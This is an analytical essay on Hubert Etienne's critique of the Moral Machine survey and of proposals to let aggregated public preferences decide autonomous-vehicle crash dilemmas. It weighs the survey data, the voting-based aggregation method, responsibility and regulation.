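# Hubert Etienne's "When AI Ethics Goes Astray" and the ethics of autonomous vehicles

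## The Moral Machine survey and the plan to turn its answers into decisions

Hubert Etienne's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, published in *Social Science Computer Review* on 28 February 2020, discusses the ethics of autonomous (self-driving) vehicles. Etienne, a French philosopher, warns against the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and against using the survey's answers to decide what cars should do. He also objects to the use of moral arguments to win favourable regulation for manufacturers.

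At the time Etienne was finishing a doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure and Sorbonne Universités and working as an associate researcher at Facebook AI Research. He gave a seminar at Oxford on 1 November 2019, according to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' notice, *Hubert Etienne Reviews Ethical Questions Relating to Autonomous Vehicles*. This account of his article relies on Eryn Rigley's summary (2022), also titled *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, on Travis LaCroix's *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), and on Etienne's abstract for a talk, Oxford Talks' *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*. In that abstract he calls theories of computational social choice a great danger for democracies. Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision, and the dispute is largely about whether such algorithms should decide who dies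 in a crash.

### From the trolley problem to the survey

The survey's questions derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to let several people die or act so that fewer die. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. According to LaCroix, Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967 while discussing abortion and the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to intend. The makers of the Moral Machine wanted people's answers to the cases, whereas philosophers often care more about how reactions differ between two similar cases, as *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) points out.

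Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put the Moral Machine site online in June 2016, partly for a practical reason. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue that even a solution all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to switch to autonomous vehicles, so someone had to find out what citizens expect.

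A visitor to the site saw a drawing of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course, and another if it swerved. In one scene, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy riding in the car. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. Each group had one to five characters from a set of twenty, which included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

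Each session had thirteen dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other twelve included two for each of six contrasts: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. In each of these twelve, the program also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether passengers or only pedestrians were at risk, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine comparisons and about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone can have seen the same one twice.

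For each comparison Awad and colleagues calculated the gap between the probability that respondents spared characters with some attribute and the probability that they spared characters with its opposite, averaging over everything else in the scene. One side always dies, so a gap of 0.49 in favour of the young means that the young survived in roughly three answers out of four. Paulo and colleagues set out all nine gaps:

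| Comparison | Side that respondents favoured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans | 0.58 |
| More lives or fewer | More lives | 0.51 |
| Young or elderly | Young | 0.49 |
| Legal crossers or jaywalkers | Legal crossers | 0.35 |
| Higher or lower social status | Higher status | 0.35 |
| Fit or less fit | Fit | 0.16 |
| Women or men | Women | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians | 0.10 |
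| Staying on course or swerving | Staying on course | 0.06 |

Nearly half a million respondents also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. None of the nine preferences reversed with respondents' age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Answers differed more by country. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia among others) and a Southern one (Latin America, with France and some territories once under French leadership). Respondents in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to youth than those elsewhere, and respondents in the Southern cluster gave more. In countries with greater economic inequality, people treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

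Awad and colleagues are fairly careful about how governments should use the survey's results. The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the population of any country. The dilemmas also assume that a car knows for certain who is in the road and who will die, which no real car does. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had rejected any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the survey. Awad and colleagues say that a government which refuses to favour children must explain why and expect a backlash when a driverless car sacrifices some, but they do not conclude that Germany should change its position.

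Awad and colleagues report that the survey collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people. The proposal to automate crash decisions used an earlier, smaller dataset of 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. Rigley mixes the two sets of figures by attributing the 39.61 million answers to 1.3 million respondents.

### How the voting-based system works

That proposal comes from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT. The paper describes a way to learn society's preferences from survey answers and consult them when a car faces a dilemma. Because the possible dilemmas outnumber the votes, the car would soon face one that nobody had voted on, so the system has to predict which outcome people would prefer.

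The first step is to collect choices between pairs of outcomes, which the Moral Machine had already done. The researchers turn each outcome into a list of 23 numbers, $x$. Twenty count the characters of each type, two record whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally, and the last is the total number of characters.

In the second step the system learns a separate model for every respondent. The model consists of 23 weights, $\beta$, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives the outcome's score, $\beta^{\top}x$, and a higher score means that the respondent finds the outcome more acceptable. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random noise to each score. The probability that a respondent picks outcome $X$ over outcome $Z$ is then

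$$P(X \text{ over } Z) = \Phi\big(\beta^{\top}(X - Z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. The system chooses the weights that make the respondent's actual answers most probable.

The third step boils 1.3 million models down to one. A car in an emergency has a split second, far too little time to poll them all. So the researchers take the plain average of everybody's weights in advance:

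$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i .$$

In the fourth step, on the road, the car computes $\hat{\beta}^{\top}x$ for each available outcome and takes the one with the highest score.

This last step looks nothing like an election, and most of the paper's theory goes into showing that it amounts to one. Suppose that voters rank the possible outcomes. Let $\pi(\sigma)$ be the share of voters who hold the ranking $\sigma$, and let $\sigma^{ab}$ be the same ranking with outcomes $a$ and $b$ trading places. Outcome $a$ *swap-dominates* outcome $b$ if

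$$\pi(\sigma) \ge \pi(\sigma^{ab}) \quad \text{for every ranking } \sigma \text{ that puts } a \text{ above } b.$$

A voting rule is *swap-dominance efficient* if, whenever $a$ swap-dominates $b$ and the rule elects $b$, it also elects $a$. A rule meets this weak condition if it treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never makes a winner lose because someone moved it up in their ranking. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, is one such rule.

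Noothigattu and colleagues then prove that within a single model of the kind they use, the outcome with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. This is because the noise is the same for every outcome, so an outcome with a higher score is more likely to rank above one with a lower score. Every swap-dominance efficient rule therefore includes the highest-scoring outcome among its winners, and the car can pick it without holding an election.

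They also get a kind of consistency that ordinary elections lack. In one of their examples, half the voters rank five outcomes x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count elects x, but removing u and v, which both lost, makes y the winner. When the Borda count is applied to a single summary model, removing losers can never change the result in this way.

The researchers tested the parts of the system separately. In tests on artificial voters with known preferences, models trained on 30 choices per voter led to the right winner in 84.3 per cent of cases, and models trained on 100 choices did so in 92.4 per cent. Moral Machine respondents made an average of about 14 choices each, from which 23 weights had to be estimated. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that this may be too few for accurate individual models, and they point to later work that improved predictions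 by sharing information across respondents' models. They also concede that some respondents may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out in the later steps.

With the real data, they could test only the summarising step. In 3,000 trial dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two matched 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. These high rates show that using the averaged model as a shortcut loses little. Nobody checked the winners against what the 1.3 million people would have chosen if asked, and the figures don't measure whether a choice was morally right.

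### What the averaging decides

The theorem about voting rules applies only after the third step, once a single model has replaced the voters. An example invented for this report shows an outcome it does not rule out. Three respondents face outcomes A and B, and their learned scores for A minus their scores for B are +1, +1 and −4. Because the system averages the respondents' weights, it also averages these differences. The average is −2/3, so the car picks B even though two of the three respondents prefer A.

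If the three people voted, A would win by two to one. A would also swap-dominate B, since with only two outcomes, one swap-dominates the other if it gets at least half the votes. Any swap-dominance efficient rule would therefore have to elect A. The system elects B without contradicting its theorem, because the theorem applies to the averaged voter, who prefers B.

The paper's own measure of accuracy averages the predicted votes instead of the scores. The first two respondents would each choose A with a probability of about 84 per cent and the third almost never would, so A's average is 56 per cent and this case would count among the system's rare errors. But this measure can also go against the majority. If the first two differences were only +0.1 each, A's average would fall to 36 per cent and B would win on both calculations, although two of the three people would still lean towards A.

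Reversals like the first one were evidently uncommon in the Moral Machine data, or the system could not have scored 98.2 per cent. Someone still has to decide whether a strong preference should outweigh two mild ones, and mathematics cannot settle that question of value. The system's measure of strength is also odd, because respondents are never asked how much they care. A large difference in scores means that the model predicts a person will choose the same way nearly every time, so someone who applies a rigid rule can count for more than someone who agonises and wavers. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to discover, so whoever designs the system has to construct one.

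Noothigattu and colleagues did not present their system as finished. They wanted it used only when all other options had failed, and they hoped later versions would apply ethical or legal principles first and use the public's preferences only where those principles did not determine a choice. They also wondered whether gender and profession should count at all in deciding who lives, though such traits did count in the version they built. Ariel Procaccia, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who started the collaboration, told The Outline for its article *What would the average human do?* that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment. Asked whom it would kill, he said it would run over one person to save two, a criminal to save someone who was not a criminal, and a homeless person to save someone with a home.

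### Which came first

Edmond Awad, the first author of the survey paper, has said that the survey's original purpose was purely descriptive. A descriptive claim is about what people think or do, while a normative claim is about what ought to be done. LaCroix reports Awad's remark from a 2018 article and contrasts it with what followed. By his account, Awad and two of his co-authors on the survey, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, cited its results in a proposal for automating ethical decisions that they published "a month later".

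The voting paper actually appeared about thirteen months before the survey results. It was already circulating as a preprint in September 2017, and on 19 October Procaccia (2017), in *Recent press*, was collecting news coverage of "our new paper". The survey results came out in Nature on 24 October 2018, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. A later version of the voting paper lists the Nature article as forthcoming.

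LaCroix's broader point still holds after the correction and is arguably stronger. The researchers had built a system for prescribing decisions while the survey was still gathering answers, whereas LaCroix has them describing public opinion first and then giving in to the temptation to prescribe from it. Awad had co-authored the voting paper, which describes the system, before the 2018 article reported his remark. Rahwan, who led the project, told MIT News that the team had two aims, to engage the public and to learn which factors people think cars should use in resolving ethical trade-offs. His project page, *Moral Machine*, lists the voting paper among the project's publications.

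Some evidence also supports Awad. He told Inside Science that experts need not cater to the public's preferences, especially those they find problematic, and the Nature paper warns policymakers against treating its data as the final word. Yet near its end, the paper also looks forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". "Descriptive" is a fair word for the paper's statistics, but it fits the project as a whole much less well. Members of the survey team had themselves proposed the normative use of the survey that Etienne attacks.

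## Etienne's objections to deciding crash dilemmas by survey

Etienne raises five main objections to letting survey answers decide what a car does in a crash. In 2020, members of the survey team published replies to some of the same criticisms, though they were answering critics in general rather than Etienne.

### Preferences and what is right

The first objection is that the survey shows which outcomes people prefer, but an outcome does not become right because many people prefer it. The survey alone therefore cannot establish what a car ought to do. Rigley considers this the most compelling part of the article. According to LaCroix, Etienne also objects that the survey and the voting-based system rely on social acceptability rather than on fairness or rightness. Awad and colleagues, who ran the survey, would probably accept that description, since they hoped their findings would contribute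 to "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics".

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, make the same objection independently. No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion, so using a survey to decide how cars should behave also requires a moral premise. The obvious candidate is that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people actually have. Kim and colleagues reject it because people often behave badly. Most cheat a little, and some societies have condoned slavery. Trainers could keep the bad examples away from the machine, but then its standards would be the trainers' own.

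Kim and colleagues also consider a utilitarian defence. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and a system that learns people's "utilities" can seem to calculate this. But such scores only measure what people prefer, and people may prefer something out of prejudice. Kim and colleagues see no fallacy in merely summarising a culture's preferences, but they think a designer commits one by building the summary into a car and supposing that this makes the car moral.

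A more modest premise is that public preferences should count for something, as the survey team argues in its 2020 reply. The team says that regulations should be written by policy experts rather than settled by referendum, but that the experts need to know what citizens prefer. They might use those preferences to break a tie among themselves or to prepare for a backlash. The team doesn't infer right and wrong from the poll here, but its argument also doesn't support programming a car to pick whichever outcome has the highest average score.

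Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, want public preferences to have a larger part in regulation. They adapt a method called "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", which Hölzer (2025) describes in *Enter Technico*, a review of their book. Under this method, a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. Researchers first have to "launder" the preferences by screening out those that reflect bias or a badly designed study. If the result is still unclear, human rights break the tie.

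Hölzer, a doctoral candidate who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, likes the method but finds it underspecified. In traditional reflective equilibrium, people revise their principles and their judgements about cases in light of each other. Paulo and Kirchmair seem to just add the two together without saying how much weight each should get. Human rights may also rule out some policies without identifying the best of the rest. These gaps are real, but they concern how much public opinion should count. Etienne's logical point doesn't settle that question, because it shows only that a survey result is not enough on its own.

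### Who answered, and how carefully

Etienne also doubts that the answers are good evidence of what people think. The respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy, and nobody could check whether their clicks expressed what they believed to be most ethical. They also gave first impressions instead of reasoning about the cases. Rigley quotes Etienne's conclusion that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". LaCroix adds that opinions about these dilemmas may be highly volatile over time.

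The unrepresentative sample seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, questioned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, whom they had recruited to resemble the national populations in age, gender and ethnicity. About half of them had to choose between two groups, as on the Moral Machine site, and their answers closely matched the worldwide results. So an excess of technology enthusiasts probably doesn't explain those results, at least in these two countries. (People who join online survey panels may of course be fairly tech-savvy themselves.)

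The Moral Machine had no time limit, so visitors didn't have to answer on first impressions. An experiment in November 2021 tested whether haste changes the answers. The researchers recruited 406 people online and gave each eight dilemmas that varied the number of people at risk and the colour of the traffic light. Some participants had unlimited time and others had 15 seconds, roughly the average time people had taken in a small pretest. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and they let everyone answer "no preference".

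Participants chose to swerve in 62.5 per cent of 3,158 answers and to stay on course in 18.6 per cent. They expressed no preference in the other 18.9 per cent, an answer the Moral Machine did not allow. Those under time pressure were more likely to choose swerving, while the point of view made no significant difference. Participants still tended to favour the larger group and people obeying the signal. The scenes left out age, gender and status, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure affects preferences about them. The 15-second limit was also only mild pressure.

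Some critics have the opposite worry, that we can learn nothing about a real emergency from people answering at leisure. The survey team replies that it never wanted to copy the reflexes of a stressed driver, since engineers can program a car in advance to do what people think best "from the comfort of an armchair". This answers those critics well, but it makes Etienne's complaint harder to dismiss. If the answers are valuable because people had time to reflect, someone should find out whether they actually reflected.

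There is also some evidence of volatility. In another part of the 2021 experiment, participants read descriptions of driverless cars and rated how likely they were to use them. Crash figures made them less willing, and comparisons with human drivers' crashes made them more willing again. But the ratings measured willingness to use driverless cars rather than judgements about whom to spare, and the researchers did not question the same people again months later, which would better test whether people change their minds.

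Etienne's conclusion about aggregation is too sweeping as a general claim. If many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their average may be better than most individual guesses, because errors in different directions cancel out. But the jar contains a definite number of sweets, and it is controversial whether moral dilemmas have correct answers in the same way. Averaging also does not remove a bias that most people share, and the Moral Machine answers about social status appear to contain one.

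### Age, gender and social status

The survey let people choose whom to spare by age, gender and social status, which Etienne considers morally irrelevant. If he is right, many of the answers rest on bad reasons, and a system that learns from them will base its decisions on the same irrelevant traits.

Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-authored the survey, has said the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to inform policy, as Hölzer reports from Paulo and Kirchmair's book. That may excuse the survey, but the voting-based system learned from the same characters. Leaving a feature out does not avoid the problem either. The survey left out race, which Kim and colleagues point out was itself an ethical choice. The omission made the data a less accurate record of people's biases and did not justify the remaining preferences. Bigman and Gray add that a survey forcing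 people to choose between black and white victims might reveal racial bias, but this wouldn't mean people wanted racist cars on the road.

Their main study tested what happens when people can decline to discriminate. About half the participants had to choose which group to save, while the other 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those with the extra option preferred to treat men and women equally. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair cite the results for age from the study's supplement, where 96.1 per cent of those forced to choose saved children over the elderly, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment.

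Awad and colleagues, the survey team, replied in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that Bigman and Gray's first two options said the car would kill someone, whereas "treat equally" did not mention killing and sounded purely positive. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this problem. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they worded the extra option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but Awad and colleagues note that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

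Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after the thirteen dilemmas. There was one slider for each of the nine preferences, and the midpoint meant treating both sides equally. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still mostly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and legal crossers. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, in line with the weak preferences in the dilemmas. The results differed only for social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suspect an implicit bias and say that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. This supports Etienne, because the voting-based system learned from the dilemmas and not from the sliders.

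The slider results for age are less conclusive. Each slider started near the preference implied by the visitor's earlier answers, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. It is also unclear what "equality" meant to participants in either study, since a car that ignores age still needs some way to decide what to do.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced "equality" with definite rules. They gave 102 people nine dilemmas about age, gender or status. In each, participants could save one person, save the other, or have the car follow an impartial rule, which was to stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial rule 68 per cent of the time, and staying on course was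 the most popular of the three. The results for gender and age, next to those of the earlier studies, are:

| What participants could choose instead of favouring one side | Participants | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

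The samples differ, and the last one is small. Still, opposition to choosing by gender hardly changes with the wording, while opposition to choosing by age falls by almost half as the alternative becomes more concrete. Most people apparently agree with Etienne about gender and, judging by the second and third studies, about status. They are divided or undecided about age.

Moral theories also disagree about age. In an example Hölzer takes from Paulo and Kirchmair's book, Kantian ethics forbids any distinction by personal features, while a utilitarian would favour the young because they have more life ahead of them. Paulo and Kirchmair settle the conflict by appealing to the human right to non-discrimination, and conclude that the car should ignore age. They reach the same conclusion as Etienne, but they argue that age is irrelevant, and he needs to do so too.

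However, 81.6 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study still preferred to save more lives, and Paulo and Kirchmair treat this preference as perhaps their book's most important finding. Hölzer suspects that Paulo and Kirchmair misread the figure and that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment, but this is unlikely. In the first study, 60.0 per cent chose to save more lives. Bigman and Gray say that the second study's results differed substantially from the first's only on lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. If 81.6 per cent had chosen equal treatment over saving more lives, that would have been another large difference.

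Engineers may not be able to give a car such preferences anyway. Current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, according to Hölzer, and cannot always count the people in front of them. But a car that ignores age can still put children at greater risk, because sensors have more trouble detecting small bodies. Engineers may therefore need to label children as children in the training data to make the car equally safe for everyone, even though age should not decide who is saved.

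Cars also distribute risk in ordinary traffic, for instance by how much room they leave a cyclist. The survey team imagines two programs that would each cut deaths from 100 to 20. With the first, 15 passengers and 5 cyclists would die, and with the second, 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Choosing between them requires a view on how to share risk between passengers and cyclists. The team concedes that the Moral Machine data do not solve this problem but considers them a useful starting point for research.

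Etienne also objects that the experiment distracted people from other issues in AI ethics, such as surveillance and hacking by terrorists. The team has answered a similar complaint by saying that social scientists can do the polling while carmakers work on safety. This addresses the concern about engineers' time, but not Etienne's worry about public attention.

### Responsibility for the car's choice

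Etienne's fourth objection is that letting a car decide who dies breaks the chain of responsibility. Only a moral agent, someone who can act for reasons and answer for what they do, can bear moral responsibility for such a decision, and a car is not a moral agent. The objection applies even if the car makes the choice that everyone would want.

The natural reply is that the car only carries out decisions made by people. Engineers build the software, a company sells it and legislators permit it, and all of them can answer for what they did. Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving, for example, requires a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid harming one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. Hölzer compares this with a United Nations regulation for less automated cars, which allows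 a car to swerve only if that is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision in the new path and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. If someone dies when a car follows such rules, the people who wrote them can be identified.

Courts can hold companies liable as well. Car accidents already account for more than half of all trials in the American tort system, according to a passage quoted in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), so judges' reactions to autonomous vehicles will matter a great deal. Some evidence suggests that judges assign more liability to these vehicles than to human drivers. But liability is not the same as moral responsibility, since a manufacturer may have to pay for a death that nobody chose or foresaw.

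Etienne's objection is strongest here. The survey team acknowledges that programmers may not know how a learning machine reached its decision, or whether a bias came from the machine's design or from the human behaviour it learned from. People are less clearly to blame for a choice they could not have predicted. The voting-based system does better than most in this respect, since it decides by 23 weights and an inspector could read off how much a child counts against an executive. But its designers could say that the public made the decision, while each of the 1.3 million respondents contributed less than a millionth of the average, so someone would have to take responsibility for choosing to use the average.

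Rigley reports that Etienne would leave ethical decisions to human drivers. That is impossible in a car with no driver, and Hölzer notes that asking a standby driver to take over moments before a collision is pointless. He thinks cars should brake by default, because swerving creates dangers that the system cannot predict well. Such a rule would leave the software far fewer choices between victims. Regulators would still be choosing who bears the risk, but they would do so in advance and could defend their choice in public.

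### Voting and debate

Etienne's final objection is that people settle moral dilemmas by reasoning and arguing about them, not by voting, and that they have a right to their own opinions. A system that only counts preferences leaves out the reasoning. In the Oxford Talks abstract for his 2019 lecture, he extends the criticism to democracy as a whole. He does not explain the danger there, but he plausibly means that officials who can compute the will of the people from their clicks will see less need to let them argue.

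Taken literally, the objection would count against much of ordinary politics. Parliaments vote on matters of life and death, and few people think this means abandoning reasoning. But members of a parliament can hear the arguments first, propose amendments and repeal a law that turns out badly. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose between two outcomes that someone else had written, and did not have to give a reason or listen to anyone else's. The voting-based system even decides dilemmas that nobody has voted on.

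The survey team's plan for regulation does leave room for argument. Engineers would explain what the machines can do, and philosophers, lawyers and social theorists would propose how the machines should behave. Behavioural scientists would measure what the public expects, and regulators would monitor the cars and publish the results. The team expects this to take many rounds and perhaps to be "painfully slow". Paulo and Kirchmair also call for broad public debate. As Hölzer describes it, philosophers would help to formulate principles, point out their implications and criticise them.

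Etienne's objection has little force against a survey used in this way, to give people something to argue about. It is much stronger against a car programmed to use the averaged preferences directly. But neither the survey team nor Paulo and Kirchmair say how much a poll should count once the debate has produced good reasons against the majority's view.

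## The charge that moral argument is used to promote driverless cars

The second part of Etienne's article is about how people argue for driverless cars. Supporters often point out that human drivers make terrible mistakes that the machines could avoid. Etienne replies that this does not make it good to put the cars on the road, or give solid support for regulation that favours their makers. He calls the practice the instrumentalisation of ethical discourse, meaning, in words Rigley quotes, the use of moral considerations "as leverage to develop a favorable regulation for manufacturers".

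### From saving lives to lighter rules

The argument Etienne has in mind is roughly that driverless cars crash less than people do, so the sooner they replace human drivers, the fewer people will die. On this argument, strict rules lead to more deaths because they slow the change.

One version of the charge concerns liability. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reports that some scholars fear crushing liability would discourage manufacturers from building cars that could save lives, and ask whether the law should be designed to prevent this. Others answer that if the cars really are safer, litigation and insurance will cost less overall, so manufacturers can bear the liability. Governments seem to have favoured the manufacturers. Martinho and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that governments had so far avoided strict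 measures in order to promote the technology.

Members of the Moral Machine team have made a similar argument. In 2016 Bonnefon, Rahwan and Azim Shariff warned that a law forcing cars to minimise casualties might delay adoption for so long that more people would die from the delay than the law would save. Furey and Hill (2020) quote the passage in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. The 2016 argument is against one rule, and it depends on how long the delay would be.

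The weakest step in the argument is the claim that strict rules lead to more deaths. A rule that makes a company fix a fault before it sells the car may save lives, and it may also make people more willing to ride. In his three arguments, as Rigley reports them, Etienne questions whether the cars would do as much good as their supporters say, but he does not address the claim about strict rules.

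In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), Etienne asked readers to help spread awareness of the dangers of deploying driverless cars and of a "clear lack of neutrality" among many academics and industry experts. He found it unacceptable to use ethical discourse to avoid regulation and distract people from the real issues. He named nobody, though he referred readers to his own website for more. A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says about safety, but the claim may still be true.

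Company documents give the charge some support. Intel, for example, proposed a mathematical rule for assigning fault. A car that followed it would never count as having caused an accident, which would suit a manufacturer. But Intel defended the rule by saying it would shorten investigations and increase public confidence, which is not quite the moral argument Etienne describes.

At his 2019 Oxford seminar, according to the Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, Etienne also called it morally risky to spread driverless cars while people are still debating the dilemmas. Waiting is also risky if human drivers kill more people than driverless cars would.

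### Money for the hungry

Etienne argues that the money spent developing driverless cars could save many people from starvation. This may well be true, but it is also true of money spent on films, cosmetics and most other things. Strict regulation wouldn't feed anyone, since investors who gave up on driverless cars would probably put their money into another business.

The argument works better against a government that subsidises the cars to save lives, because the government could spend the same budget on food. It may also embarrass a company that says it builds the cars to save lives. But a company with mixed motives can still make a safe car.

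### Different victims

Driverless cars would still kill some people, including some who would not have died in ordinary traffic. According to Rigley, Etienne concludes that the cars would save different people rather than more people. He bases this on the non-identity problem, a puzzle about choices that affect who will exist.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, points out that if your parents had conceived a child a few months earlier or later, that child would not have been you. He imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby and gives it a bad start in life, though its life is still worth living. Most people think she should have waited, but then she would have had a different child, and this one would never have existed. The child therefore cannot complain that her decision made things worse for it. The problem is to explain what is wrong with a choice that is worse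 for nobody.

Driverless cars don't raise this problem for people who already use the roads. If a driverless car kills someone who would otherwise have lived, that person is worse off. A closer comparison is another of Parfit's cases, in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a hundred years later it wounds a child. Parfit sees no puzzle in this case because the child would have existed anyway, so leaving the glass harms the child.

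Suppose that among a million people, 100 would die on the roads each year with human drivers and 20 with driverless cars, and that 5 of the 20 would otherwise have lived:

| | Die with driverless cars | Survive with driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Die with human drivers | 15 | 85 |
| Survive with human drivers | 5 | 999,895 |

The cars save 85 people and kill 5 others who would have lived without them. This changes who dies, but it also saves a net 80 lives and cuts the average person's risk of dying from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Before anyone knows who the victims will be, each person is 17 times as likely to be one of the 85 as one of the 5, so they have a good reason to want the cars.

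The five deaths still matter. If faulty software caused them, the survival of the other 85 would not excuse the manufacturer, and the victims' families should be able to sue. This counts against giving manufacturers immunity but not against allowing the cars.

The philosopher Patrick Lin had already connected driverless cars with Parfit in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013). He imagined cars that halved the roughly 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, saving 20,000 of those people but killing 4,000 others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had put a similar case to audiences, who were largely unconcerned. But Lin doubted that people would so readily accept cars that saved all 32,000 and killed 31,000 others, even though this would save 1,000 lives on balance. He then offered a reply to this worry, which was that if most road deaths are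 arbitrary and unpredictable, there is no reason why the original victims should be the ones to die, and so no objection to another arbitrary group taking their place.

That reply fails if the new deaths fall on a particular group. Suppose that 100,000 of the million people are cyclists, and that 10 of the original 100 deaths are theirs. With driverless cars, 7 of those 10 still die, and all 5 new victims are cyclists. Cyclists' deaths rise from 10 to 12, while everyone else's fall from 90 to 8. The totals are the same as in the table, but a cyclist's risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,300. Cyclists could fairly object that they bear more risk so that others can be safer, and a regulator who looked only at the total would miss the increase.

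Over a century or two, Parfit's problem does apply. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented. Driverless cars will also affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. But this makes it harder to object to the cars, because people who owe their existence to them can hardly complain that the cars made them worse off. Parfit also thinks that one outcome can be worse than another even when different people live in each.

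### Cars that decide by flawed principles

Etienne also argues that if the cars' decisions undermine ethical principles or the value of individuals, they will violate huge numbers of people every day, including people who never deal with a driverless car. This argument has some merit, because a law that valued homeless people's lives less would wrong every homeless person, even if no court ever applied it. One could say the same of a fleet of cars running the voting-based system, which learned to favour people of high status.

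But this is not an objection to cars that don't rank people, and in the 86 industry documents they examined, Martinho and colleagues found no company that described plans to build cars that do. The closest was Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles with nobody on board. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its cargo.

It is also hard to tell from a single crash what principle a car's designers followed. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One would devote half of the training data to unavoidable crashes. The other would leave such crashes out, because training for these rare cases could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even cause more accidents. If the second programmer is right, a car trained to save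 the most lives overall may still hit five people instead of one. Etienne would therefore have to examine how a company trains its cars for the whole range of traffic.

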